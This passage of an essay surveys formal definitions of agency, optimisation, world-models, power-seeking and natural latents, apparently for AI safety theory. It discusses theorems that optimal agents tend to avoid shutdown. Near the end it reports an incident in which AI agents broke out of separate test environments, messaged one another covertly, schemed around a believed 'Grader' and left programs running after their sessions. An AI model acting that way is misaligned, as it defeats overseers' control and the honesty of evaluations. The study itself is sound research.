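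He later noticed that the test also fails in the other direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which someone freely does what they would have ended up doing anyway. Suppose a second chess engine, which plays equally well, is ready to take over if the first disappears. Removing the first engine doesn't change the result, even though that engine was certainly optimising while it played.

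Filan worried that programmers might build hidden optimisers, like the search in the maze example, without realising it. He therefore thinks agency depends on how a system works, so an inspector would have to look inside the system to find it. Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, judge only by behaviour. By their method, AlphaGo's policy network is an agent whether it contains a hidden search or a vast collection of reflexes.

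Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) offers a definition that doesn't need a baseline. An optimising system moves towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its "basin of attraction", and still gets there if something disturbs it on the way, as long as the disturbance leaves it in the basin.

Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2). A guess of 1 becomes 1.004, and the guesses climb towards 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916 and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after interference like that. This basin has edges too, although Flint writes that any starting number will do. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and a guess of 100 makes the numbers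 grow without limit.

The ball in the valley is a weak optimising system. It rolls back to the bottom after a push, but not after being turned into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to keep the ball at the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. A thermostat qualifies together with its heater and room, since the room warms up again after someone opens a window. The bottle cap doesn't seem to qualify, because it only keeps the water where it already is and can't put it back after a spill.

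Flint doesn't count a network that identifies a face in a single pass as an optimising system. But a language model with tools can detect that a website has rejected its booking and try another site, so it recovers from disturbances that would have ruined a single reply.

Flint doesn't regard every optimising system as an agent. A tree is an optimising system, but nobody can say which part of it does the optimising. A robot moving a vase is clearly separate from the vase, and a tiny change to its memory would make it take the vase somewhere else. Reversing one sign in a chess engine's scoring would make it try to lose, and changing "Paris" to "Rome" in the language model's instructions would send the traveller to Rome. Turning a thermostat's dial would redirect it, but no such tiny change would redirect the ball.

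### Responding to changed consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects, and they call this the first formal causal definition of agents. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They think a method like that of Orseau and colleagues might classify the rock as an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. The method also gets little evidence from a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of that choice is already as short as it can be.

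Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Experimenters then change the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and give the mouse time to learn this. Going right would now succeed only 30 per cent of the time, so the mouse starts going left.

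In a causal diagram of this experiment, each variable has a "mechanism", the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mouse's choice counts as a decision because its mechanism responds to changes further along the diagram, and would stop responding if the choice no longer affected anything. Finding the cheese counts as a goal because the mouse responds to changes in it even though nothing further depends on it. The mouse's position is only a means, because the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if finding the cheese no longer depended on where it ended up.

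A thermostat fails this test. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it cools the room more as the room gets colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. The same goes for the bottle cap, since a factory would make wider caps for wider bottles, and for most networks trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward. The network's numbers are fixed after training, so it usually can't adapt, and the agent is the whole training process.

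Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This is awkward for someone who is inspecting a finished network and wants to know what it will do without its makers.

Whether the chess engine counts as an agent depends on how it works. If bishops started to move like knights, an engine that plans from a table of rules would play sensibly as soon as somebody corrected the table, while a network that learned chess under the old rules would need retraining. It isn't clear whether correcting the table informs the engine of a change or turns it into a different engine. The language model is an easier case, because people can tell it in a sentence that one of its tools now does something else, and it will often change its plan.

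Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure draws the right diagram, but only under several assumptions. One is that agents respond as well as possible to every change the experimenters make, so the procedure might miss an agent that didn't notice a change. Another is that no two agents share a goal. If a robot's goal is whatever a person wants, the procedure counts the robot and the person as one agent.

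### Acting to make predictions come true

Active inference treats goals as expectations, as in the delivery-robot example. Levine writes them as a probability distribution *g* over what the agent will observe, and the agent prefers policies with a low expected free energy:

*F*(π) = Σ E<sub>π</sub>[−log *g*(*x<sub>t</sub>*)] − Σ *I*<sub>π</sub>(*z<sub>t</sub>*; *x<sub>t</sub>*)

The first sum measures how surprising the agent's future observations *x<sub>t</sub>* would be if its goals were predictions. The second is the bonus for expected information, here about the hidden state of the world, *z<sub>t</sub>*. Critics object that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise would sit in a dark, quiet room. The usual answer is that the agent also has goals and seeks information.

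If *u* is the sum of log *g*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) over time, the first sum is expected utility with the sign reversed, so much of the emptiness problem comes back. An observer can choose a *g* that favours the bottom of the valley and describe the ball as fulfilling its expectations. To exclude the ball, the observer has to require that the system actually contain beliefs and use them to choose between policies. The thermostat then barely qualifies, since it has a preferred temperature but never compares policies or looks for information.

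An ordinary chess engine doesn't fit the formula exactly, because the formula rewards uncertainty and the engine evaluates moves only by whether they help it win. For a player who can see the whole board, the second sum measures how uncertain the coming positions are. A quiet move that leaves the opponent 32 equally likely replies would get a bonus of log 32, or about 3.5, over a move that forces a single reply.

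Language models are trained to reduce their average surprise at human writing, which resembles half of active inference. The other half is acting to make predictions come true, and this training does not settle whether a model with tools does that.

### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Only some of the verdicts in the table come from the people who proposed the definitions. The rest come from applying a definition to a case its proposers didn't discuss.

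| Definition | Thermostat | Ball in a valley | Bottle cap | Chess engine | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises some utility function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intentional stance is useful | Barely | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bits of optimisation | Some | Depends on the baseline | Some, if the baseline is no cap | Many | Many, when it succeeds |
| Robust movement to a small target set | Yes, with its heater and room | Yes, weakly | No | Yes | Yes, within limits |
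| Agent or device | About even | Device | Device | Agent | Probably an agent |
| Adapts to changed consequences | Only with its designers | No | Only with its designers | Depends on how it plans | Often, if someone tells it |
| Active inference | Barely | Only by stretching the definition | Only by stretching the definition | Not exactly | Unclear |

More facts about thermostats won't settle the first column, because nobody disagrees about how a thermostat works. Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that facts about a system alone can't settle whether it is an agent. They start from an account in which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They claim that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice made by the observer, and they call the four choices together a frame of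 reference.

The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the boundary problem with a stick in someone's hand, which can be part of the person or part of their surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. In a neural network, an observer could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and this choice can change the best policy for the "agent". The emptiness problem applies to the choice of goal, because the observer needs some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. A fixed rule that turns each input into an output adapts in the sense that its output changes with its input, but not in the sense that the rule itself changes.

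On the source of an action, Abel and colleagues rely on a point that Kenton and colleagues had already conceded about their own method. If the diagram leaves out what an agent really cares about, the method labels whatever leads to it as the goal. When the diagram has no variable for the cheese, for example, the mouse seems to want a particular square. The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the diagram is. In a common type of learning system, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser one contains a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues accept both as accurate.

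Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and say they have no formal proof, or even an exact definition of a frame. They also call the observer's choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The diagram without the cheese is worse, because it would give wrong predictions as soon as somebody moved the cheese. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that observers might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain. Filan could add that whether a network carries out a search doesn't depend on the observer, but he would first need a definition of search, and someone would have to decide which parts of the network to apply it to.

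Even if Abel and colleagues are right, agency could still have a single definition, as velocity does. A passenger walking forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Physicists have a rule for converting one into the other, but nobody has such a rule for agency, so two inspectors with different frames can't yet tell whether they really disagree.

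Without a rule for choosing the frame, a frame-dependent definition would fall short of what Wentworth wants from a true name, because people could exploit the choice. A company that wanted to avoid special safety tests could pick a frame in which its product was not an agent. Inspectors could prevent this by fixing the frame before they examined the system, based on the danger that concerned them. In a test of whether a system accepts shutdown, for instance, the boundary would have to include any copies the system had made of itself. Otherwise the original program might pass by shutting down on request while its copies kept running.

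## Testing a definition by what can be proved from it

A definition can classify thermostats and chess engines sensibly and still be useless for anything else. Researchers can test it further by trying to prove things from it. They may find that nothing meets the definition, or that everything does, as in the emptiness problem. They may find consequences that nobody built into it, as Garrabrant and colleagues did when they proved that resistance to exploitation by traders implies calibration. Or they may find that something can meet the definition without having the property it was meant to capture, as happened with a well-known theorem about world-models.

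### World-models

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), it proves only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state. Conant and Ashby counted the rule itself as the model. This result is much weaker than what people often take the theorem to mean, which is that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system.

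Suppose a caretaker has to keep a gallery equally bright in all weathers. Always keeping the shutters closed and the lamps on does this perfectly. By the theorem's definition, this rule is a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The proof may be sound, but the definition is too weak.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) defined a world-model more strictly, as a causal diagram of the agent's surroundings together with the probabilities that link each variable to its causes. They proved that an agent must have learned such a model if it keeps making good decisions when experimenters change its surroundings.

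Levine explains the proof with a choice between two medical treatments. Suppose a hidden condition affects how well treatment A works. A cures 90 per cent of patients who have the condition and 20 per cent of those who don't, while B cures half of the patients in either group. Experimenters control the proportion of patients with the condition, α, and tell the doctor what it is. A's overall cure rate is

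0.9α + 0.2(1 − α) = 0.2 + 0.7α

This equals B's cure rate of 0.5 when α is 3/7, or about 0.43. A doctor who always makes the best choice will therefore give B when α is below 3/7 and A when it is above.

An observer can use the switch to find out what the doctor believes. Suppose the observer knows every cure rate except A's rate for patients with the condition, *x*. If the doctor switches at α*, then

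0.2 + (*x* − 0.2)α* = 0.5, so *x* = 0.2 + 0.3/α*

A switch at 3/7 gives *x* = 0.9, which is correct. A doctor who switched at 0.6 would be acting as if *x* were only 0.7. The full proof repeats this inference with many different changes to the surroundings. Each change reveals another probability, until the observer has the whole model.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also allowed for some regret, the amount by which an agent's results fall short of the best possible. Suppose the doctor's choices never lower the cure rate by more than 0.02. The two cure rates differ by 0.7 × |α − 3/7|, so the switch must come between 0.40 and about 0.457, and the observer's estimate of *x* will be between 0.86 and 0.95. In general, if the regret is at most δ, the error in each recovered probability is at most γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ for small δ.

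If the agent has no regret, the observer can recover the causal relations among all the variables that influence the agent's utility, including variables the agent never sees. This is surprising because the observer sees only which actions the agent prefers. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that someone with a nearly accurate causal model can find decisions with little regret. For this kind of agent, a causal model is exactly the knowledge needed to adapt, which is good evidence for the definition.

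The theorem has a few exceptions. For example, an agent can make perfect decisions without knowing about a variable that affects how much the results vary but not their average. The assumptions are a more serious limit. The theorem assumes that the agent can cope with a very large set of changes and knows which change has happened. It also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the variables its utility depends on. This rules out a robot moving through a building, because each move changes the situation the robot faces next.

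Richens, Abel and colleagues dealt with agents that act in many steps. Here a world-model is a list of estimates of P<sub>*ss′*</sub>(*a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. They assumed that the agent can see the state, that there are finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent accepts goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then estimate every probability with an error of at most

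√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. Suppose an agent is at least half as successful as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. If P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. With 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most 0.01. So even an agent that often fails must know a lot about its surroundings if it can pursue very long goals at all.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001, the same agent with 101 sub-goals could be wrong by 0.006, six times the true probability, so it might not know that the event was possible. This matters for safety because the events people most want an AI system to foresee may be rare.

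To extract the model, the observer sets the agent goals that force it to choose between two incompatible outcomes. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a simple version. Suppose a delivery robot often has to push open a door that sticks, and it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The observer gives it this goal for different values of *k*: either turn left now and then get the door open at most *k* times in ten tries, or turn right now and then get it open more than *k* times. A robot that chooses well will turn right when *k* is 6 or less and left when *k* is 7 or more. From this switch, the observer can infer that the robot's success rate is between about 65 and 74 per cent. Using more than ten tries in the goal would narrow the range.

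Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only goals one step ahead doesn't need a world-model. Even if it is perfect at such goals, its choices give no information about the probabilities. A thermostat, for instance, can react to the current temperature. Their definition therefore separates agents that need a model from those that don't, which the good regulator theorem did not do.

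They tested the extraction method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Agents that make mistakes and can't see everything

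Nayebi's theorems cover agents like these, which do well on average but fail at some goals. They also cover agents that choose partly at random and agents that see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the earlier result to these last two kinds of agent.

Nayebi asks the agent to bet on whether something will happen after a particular series of actions. Suppose the better bet wins 80 per cent of the time. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability *w* wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6*w*. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible result, is 0.6*w*/0.8, or 0.75*w*. If the regret is 0.03, the agent makes the worse bet only 4 per cent of the time, so it must have some way of telling which outcome is more likely.

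The same argument shows when an agent needs a memory. Suppose the robot faces a closed door. It has a 20 per cent chance of getting through if it earlier saw someone lock the door, and an 80 per cent chance if it saw someone unlock it. The door looks the same either way. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it will bet on getting through with the same probability in both, and whatever that probability is, its average regret will be 0.375. A robot with a lower average regret must remember what it saw.

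Bets of this kind can't reveal exact probabilities, because the best bet is the same whether the chance is 60 per cent or 80 per cent. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. As that chance rises, the agent switches to the lottery, and the point at which it switches reveals the probability, as it did for the doctor. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and at most 0.15 for an agent with an average regret of 0.01.

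In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026), Nayebi suggests using such results to design tests that reveal something about an unfamiliar agent's internals without inspecting them directly. But the tests can only reveal distinctions that affect performance on the chosen tasks. For example, if no task depends on whether someone is watching, good performance is no evidence that the agent can tell when it is being watched.

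Even when a test works, the theorems don't show how the agent stores what it knows. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's policy contains the information, but they say this doesn't mean the agent plans with it. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also contain a world-model in their sense. An inspector could use these theorems to learn what a system must know, but not to determine whether it runs a hidden search.

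The observer also has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. A doctor who switches treatments at α = 0.6 may think that A cures only 70 per cent of patients with the condition, or may know the correct figure and dislike A's side effects. At α = 0.6, A cures 62 per cent of patients overall, so a doctor who thought the side effects were as bad as a 12-point drop in that cure rate would switch there too. Levine notes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both a goal and a world-model from behaviour alone, because many combinations fit. This is a serious gap for AI safety, because a trained system's goal is often what people most need to find out.

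### Coherent preferences

Coherence theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, concern the goal. In symbols, their theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet the four conditions has a utility function *u*, and likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)*u*(ω)

where L(ω) and M(ω) are the probabilities that each lottery gives to outcome ω.

The usual proof gets the numbers from another switching point. For the delivery robot, the best outcome is a parcel that arrives on time and the worst is a lost one. Suppose the robot can choose between a late parcel for certain and a gamble that delivers the parcel on time with probability *p* and otherwise loses it. The robot prefers the gamble when *p* is 1 and the late parcel when *p* is 0. Since its preferences can't reverse suddenly, it must be indifferent at some value in between. If that value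 is 0.4, a late parcel is worth 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which matches the 4 out of 10 in the original example.

The main road gives equal chances of an on-time parcel and a late one. Since the robot regards a late parcel and the gamble as equally good, it can replace the late parcel with the gamble. The main road then amounts to a 0.7 chance of delivering on time and a 0.3 chance of losing the parcel. The short cut offers 0.8 and 0.2, so the robot must prefer it. The robot chooses as if it multiplied utilities by probabilities, although nobody assumed that it does. The utilities are unique, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

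The theorem therefore shows that a utility function can describe preferences that meet the conditions, but it gives no reason to think that a particular system's preferences do meet them. Richens and colleagues note that theorems of this general kind may even assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing.

People usually expect real agents to meet the conditions because of the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone poorer, as with the swaps between tea, coffee and juice. Levine suggests that competition may eliminate agents that can be exploited in this way. But the drinks example involves circular preferences, and Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that money-pump arguments don't establish completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two lotteries. The theorem can't justify completeness either, because it assumes completeness.

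Consider again the person who has no preference between law and music, even if the law firm offers another $100 a year. Suppose this person has the better-paid law job. A trader could offer to swap it for the music job, then to swap the music job for the law job without the extra $100. The person has no preference against either swap, but accepting both would cost them $100 a year. They can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one they have already given up. They would then turn down the second swap and keep the music job, without having to decide whether music is better than law.

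Someone who thinks preferences should be complete can reply that the rule protects the person from losses but makes them miss gains. Suppose a coin toss decides which job the person starts with. On heads, they get the ordinary law job and can swap it for music. On tails, they get the music job and can swap it for law with the extra $100. Never swapping gives them equal chances of law and music, while always swapping gives them equal chances of music and better-paid law, which is plainly better. So they would do better to commit to swapping in advance, and anyone who did so would act as if they ranked music between the two law jobs.

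This reply also bears on Thornley's proposal for an agent that doesn't care when it is shut down. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a robot is due to shut down at noon or in the evening. The robot could commit to switching to the other time whichever way the coin landed. Each shutdown time would be as likely as before, but if switching to noon let the robot deliver an extra parcel by then, it would gain from the commitment. Thornley's further conditions would have to rule out such commitments.

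Thornley is right that the theorem doesn't show that an agent's preferences must be complete. The reply shows that agents able to make commitments have some reason to fill the gaps in their preferences. Coherence theorems don't describe training, so they can't show whether it produces agents that fill those gaps.

### Power-seeking

Soares and colleagues argued informally that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021).

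They define the power of a position, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose a goal gives each final outcome a random value between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets 1/2 on average, one that can choose the better of two gets 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three gets 3/4.

Suppose a robot comes to a junction. Turning left leads to shutdown, and turning right leads to a room where it can choose among three other outcomes. Take any goal that gives the four outcomes different values, and shuffle the values in every possible way. Shutdown has the highest value in a quarter of the shuffles, so turning right is best in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind for agents in worlds with finitely many states. In the situations they describe, the best policies for most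 goals keep the agent running and its options open.

This doesn't follow directly from the definition of power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to more power than another but isn't more likely to be the best choice. So they had to prove the connection between power and good policies and find when it holds.

Both the definition and its relevance are open to dispute. As with definitions of agency, the result depends on the observer's choice of description, in this case on how they count outcomes. Suppose the robot's arm can stop in any of five positions when it shuts down, and someone counts each as a different outcome. Shutdown now accounts for five of the eight outcomes, so turning left is best in five eighths of the shuffles. The theorem now favours shutdown, although the robot and the building haven't changed. "Power" in this sense also needn't mean power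 over people, since the robot has it even in an empty building.

The theorem also assumes that agents follow the best possible policy, which real systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces this assumption with a weaker one. A decision-maker is retargetable, roughly, if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The definition covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the outcomes, even if it doesn't choose the best one.

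The theorem is harder to connect to systems trained by reinforcement learning. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that trained policies will tend to seek power for most reward functions, to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. Levine warns that trained agents often don't adopt the reward as their goal, and refers readers to Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target".

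Even if a system did adopt its reward as a goal, developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling values at random, so a result about most possible goals is weak evidence about the few that people would use. The theorem does establish that ordinary planning can lead a system to avoid shutdown, without any special cause such as a survival instinct. How likely a trained system is to do this depends on how training shapes its goals, which the theorem doesn't cover.

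### Natural latents

If an observer extracted a world-model from an agent, the model would describe the world using some set of variables. Levine asks whose variables these would be. They might not correspond to any human concept. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when one agent can be sure of translating its concepts into another's.

Suppose a parcel has two labels. Both begin with the same order number, which is followed by random digits that differ between the labels. A "latent" is a variable that an agent uses to explain what it observes. The order number is a natural latent because it meets two conditions:

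1. **Mediation.** It accounts for everything the labels have in common. Once someone knows the order number, reading one label gives them no further information about the other.
2. **Redundancy.** Someone can work it out from either label alone.

If the labels are *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> and the latent is Λ, the conditions are

P(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) × P(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ)

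H(Λ | *X*<sub>1</sub>) = H(Λ | *X*<sub>2</sub>) = 0

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Suppose that Alice thinks in terms of order numbers. Bob makes the same predictions about the labels but uses some other variable, which also meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Bob's variable must determine the order number. Otherwise, the labels would have something in common that his variable didn't explain. Alice can therefore be sure that her concept can be translated into Bob's terms, even if she knows nothing else about how he thinks.

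They also proved that only natural latents provide this guarantee. Bob might use the whole of the first label as his variable. This strange choice meets the mediation condition, because someone who knows the first label can't learn anything more about it from the second. He might equally use the second label. If Alice wants a translation in both cases, she has to use something that Bob could read off either label alone.

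This converse is stronger evidence for the definition than a list of good examples would be. Wentworth and Lorell set out to guarantee translation and showed that their two conditions are exactly what that requires.

Few things in the world fit the conditions as exactly as the labels do, so both theorems allow for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether most of the tosses were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because it accounts for everything the two batches have in common. The majority result nearly meets the redundancy condition, because the two batches usually have the same majority. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the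 first. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are very close to fair.

The theorem states that the bias determines the majority result up to an uncertainty of at most

ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub> = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Here ε<sub>med</sub> and ε<sub>red</sub> are the errors in the two conditions. So if Alice thinks of coins as "mostly heads" or "mostly tails" and Bob thinks in terms of exact biases, Alice's concept translates well into Bob's terms.

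Bob's concept doesn't translate back into Alice's, since a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time both give mostly heads. The majority result isn't a natural latent, because it leaves out much of what the two batches have in common.

Many sets of observations have no useful natural latent, even an approximate one. The theorems assume that the two agents make the same predictions and divide their observations into the same parts, and that each has a variable that fully explains the connection between the parts. Wentworth and Lorell expect temperature to be an approximate natural latent for a gas in a closed container, because any reasonably large portion of the gas reveals it. Nobody has shown that "diamond" is one, let alone "what people value". The theorems also don't show that trained networks use natural latents, although Wentworth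 and Lorell give reasons to expect that they do.

### A mistaken proof and its repair

A related result turned out to be wrong. It concerned a looser kind of natural latent, which can include some randomness of its own. For this kind, redundancy means only that someone who has seen one label learns nothing more about the latent from the other, though they may still be unable to work it out exactly. A conjecture, which carried a bounty, held that wherever a good latent of the looser kind exists, a strict one that is nearly as good also exists.

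In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which appeared to supply a key step. They replaced the latent with a new one, drawn at random using only the second label. The new latent automatically meets one half of the redundancy condition, and they claimed to prove that it also comes close to meeting the other half. Relying on this step, they announced a proof of the whole conjecture.

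Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, who were working on a Dovetail project, had been planning to try for the bounty themselves. They decided to study the proof and try to improve its error bound. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they recall finding a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until these showed that the error in the flawed step could be arbitrarily large.

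The problem was how the proof measured error. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise of someone who predicts with one probability distribution when another is correct. Its value depends on which of the two is correct. Suppose distribution P gives an event a probability of one in a million and distribution Q gives it one in a hundred. If P is correct, someone who uses Q has 0.014 bits of extra surprise, because the event almost never happens. If Q is correct, someone who uses P has 0.12 bits, and this figure grows without limit as P's probability for the event approaches zero. Similarly, cases that hardly counted towards the original latent's error could count heavily towards the new one's.

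Lorell published a repaired version on 31 October 2025. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds one bit. By this measure, the new latent meets one half of the redundancy condition perfectly. Its errors on the other half and on mediation are each at most five times the sum of the original errors.

Even with the repair, Harwood and Gillen couldn't prove the conjecture in its original form, but their computer searches suggested that it was true. In the cases they checked, the best strict latent's total error was at most about 1.82 times that of the best loose one. The theorems in *Natural Latents* are unaffected, since they use the strict definition and their proofs don't rely on the faulty step.

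The mistake showed that the definition leaves open how to measure error. An exact natural latent has no error, so the choice of measure doesn't matter. But most interesting natural latents are approximate, and whether a variable counts as approximately natural can depend on the measure. When Lorell published the repair, he and Wentworth weren't sure whether to adopt the new measure for the rest of their work.

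## Testing a definition on existing AI systems

A proof shows what follows from a definition, but not whether real systems fit it. One way to check is to run experiments on existing AI models. People interested in agent foundations disagree about whether such experiments can help.

### Whether experiments can help yet

Altair doesn't plan any experiments. In his 2025 post on LessWrong, he wrote that asking him about them is like asking why he hasn't soldered up a prototype. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to study it would be far too dangerous. In his view, existing models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and need to understand it better. As precedents, he cited the theory of quantum computing, much of which was developed before any quantum computer existed, and the first nuclear detonations,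 which physicists mostly got right at the first attempt.

A critic replied that Altair does have test cases: people, who are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and current models, on which anyone can run inexpensive experiments. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, the critic saw no reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI. The critic also distrusted comparisons with the theory of computation, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't, and because computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory.

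Another reader answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thought experiments gave physics some of its most important concepts. The critic replied that those ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them, corrected them and sometimes threw them out.

A different commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, a theory of fundamental physics that is hard to test because it deals with energies far beyond the reach of experiments. The commenter thought agent foundations had made itself similarly hard to test by studying idealised superintelligent systems. A researcher in the field called this a misconception, because the aim was a general theory of agency that would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The commenter asked to see some of these predictions. Another researcher had predicted that language models would be fairly good, without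 extra training, at predicting sequences from the distribution that Solomonoff's idealised learner uses. Apparently they are, though the researcher described the link to theory as very loose.

Altair said that he constantly checks his assumptions against what he knows of the world. He doesn't train networks, because he doesn't yet have a theory that makes strong claims, and he thought getting one might take a few more years. That is a fair reason to put off experiments, but they are still relevant. A general theory of agents should cover people and existing models, and other researchers already have definitions precise enough to test.

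The behaviour of agents in 2026 also weakens Altair's claim that current models don't display the phenomenon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August on the break-in at Hugging Face. According to a summary in the newsletter One Useful Thing, OpenAI was running the agents in separate test environments, but they found a way to leave one another messages on a shared service for downloading software. Many became preoccupied with a "Grader" that they believed would inspect how they had reached their answers, although only the answers were checked. Some left behind programs that would report on the grading to other agents after their own runs had ended. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack.

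These agents may still be much weaker than the ones Altair has in mind, so studying them may not reveal how stronger ones would behave. But they kept pursuing their goal of a good score when something blocked them, and they planned around a false belief about their surroundings. Nobody could have made sense of their behaviour without knowing both the goal and the belief. A theory of agents ought to explain how to identify both.

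### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from Dennett's intentional stance, as Orseau and colleagues did. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much assuming that a system has a goal improves predictions of its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues instead calculated the probability that a system is an agent.

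Suppose a mouse can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right. An observer who is guessing gives each direction a probability of 1/2. An observer who thinks the mouse wants the cheese can make better predictions, but has to allow for mice that sometimes go the wrong way. MEG covers every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, the observer predicts the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse.

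This behaviour gives action *a* in situation *s* a probability π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) proportional to *e*<sup>β*Q*(*s*, *a*)</sup>. Here *Q* is roughly the utility the action can be expected to lead to, and β is how reliably the mouse picks the better action. If β is zero, the mouse moves at random. If the mouse really follows policy π and has *n* actions to choose from, its score is

MEG(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[Σ (log π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*))]

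The sum covers all of the mouse's decisions, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what it actually does. The table gives the score in bits for a single choice, if cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1.

| Chance of going towards the cheese | Best β | Average surprise (bits) | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0 | 1 |
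| 0.1 | −1.10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

For the mouse that finds the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the observer's average surprise is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. Guessing would average 1 bit, so knowing the goal reduces the surprise by 0.53 bits. A mouse that goes the wrong way 90 per cent of the time gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such cases a negative score if people find this odd.

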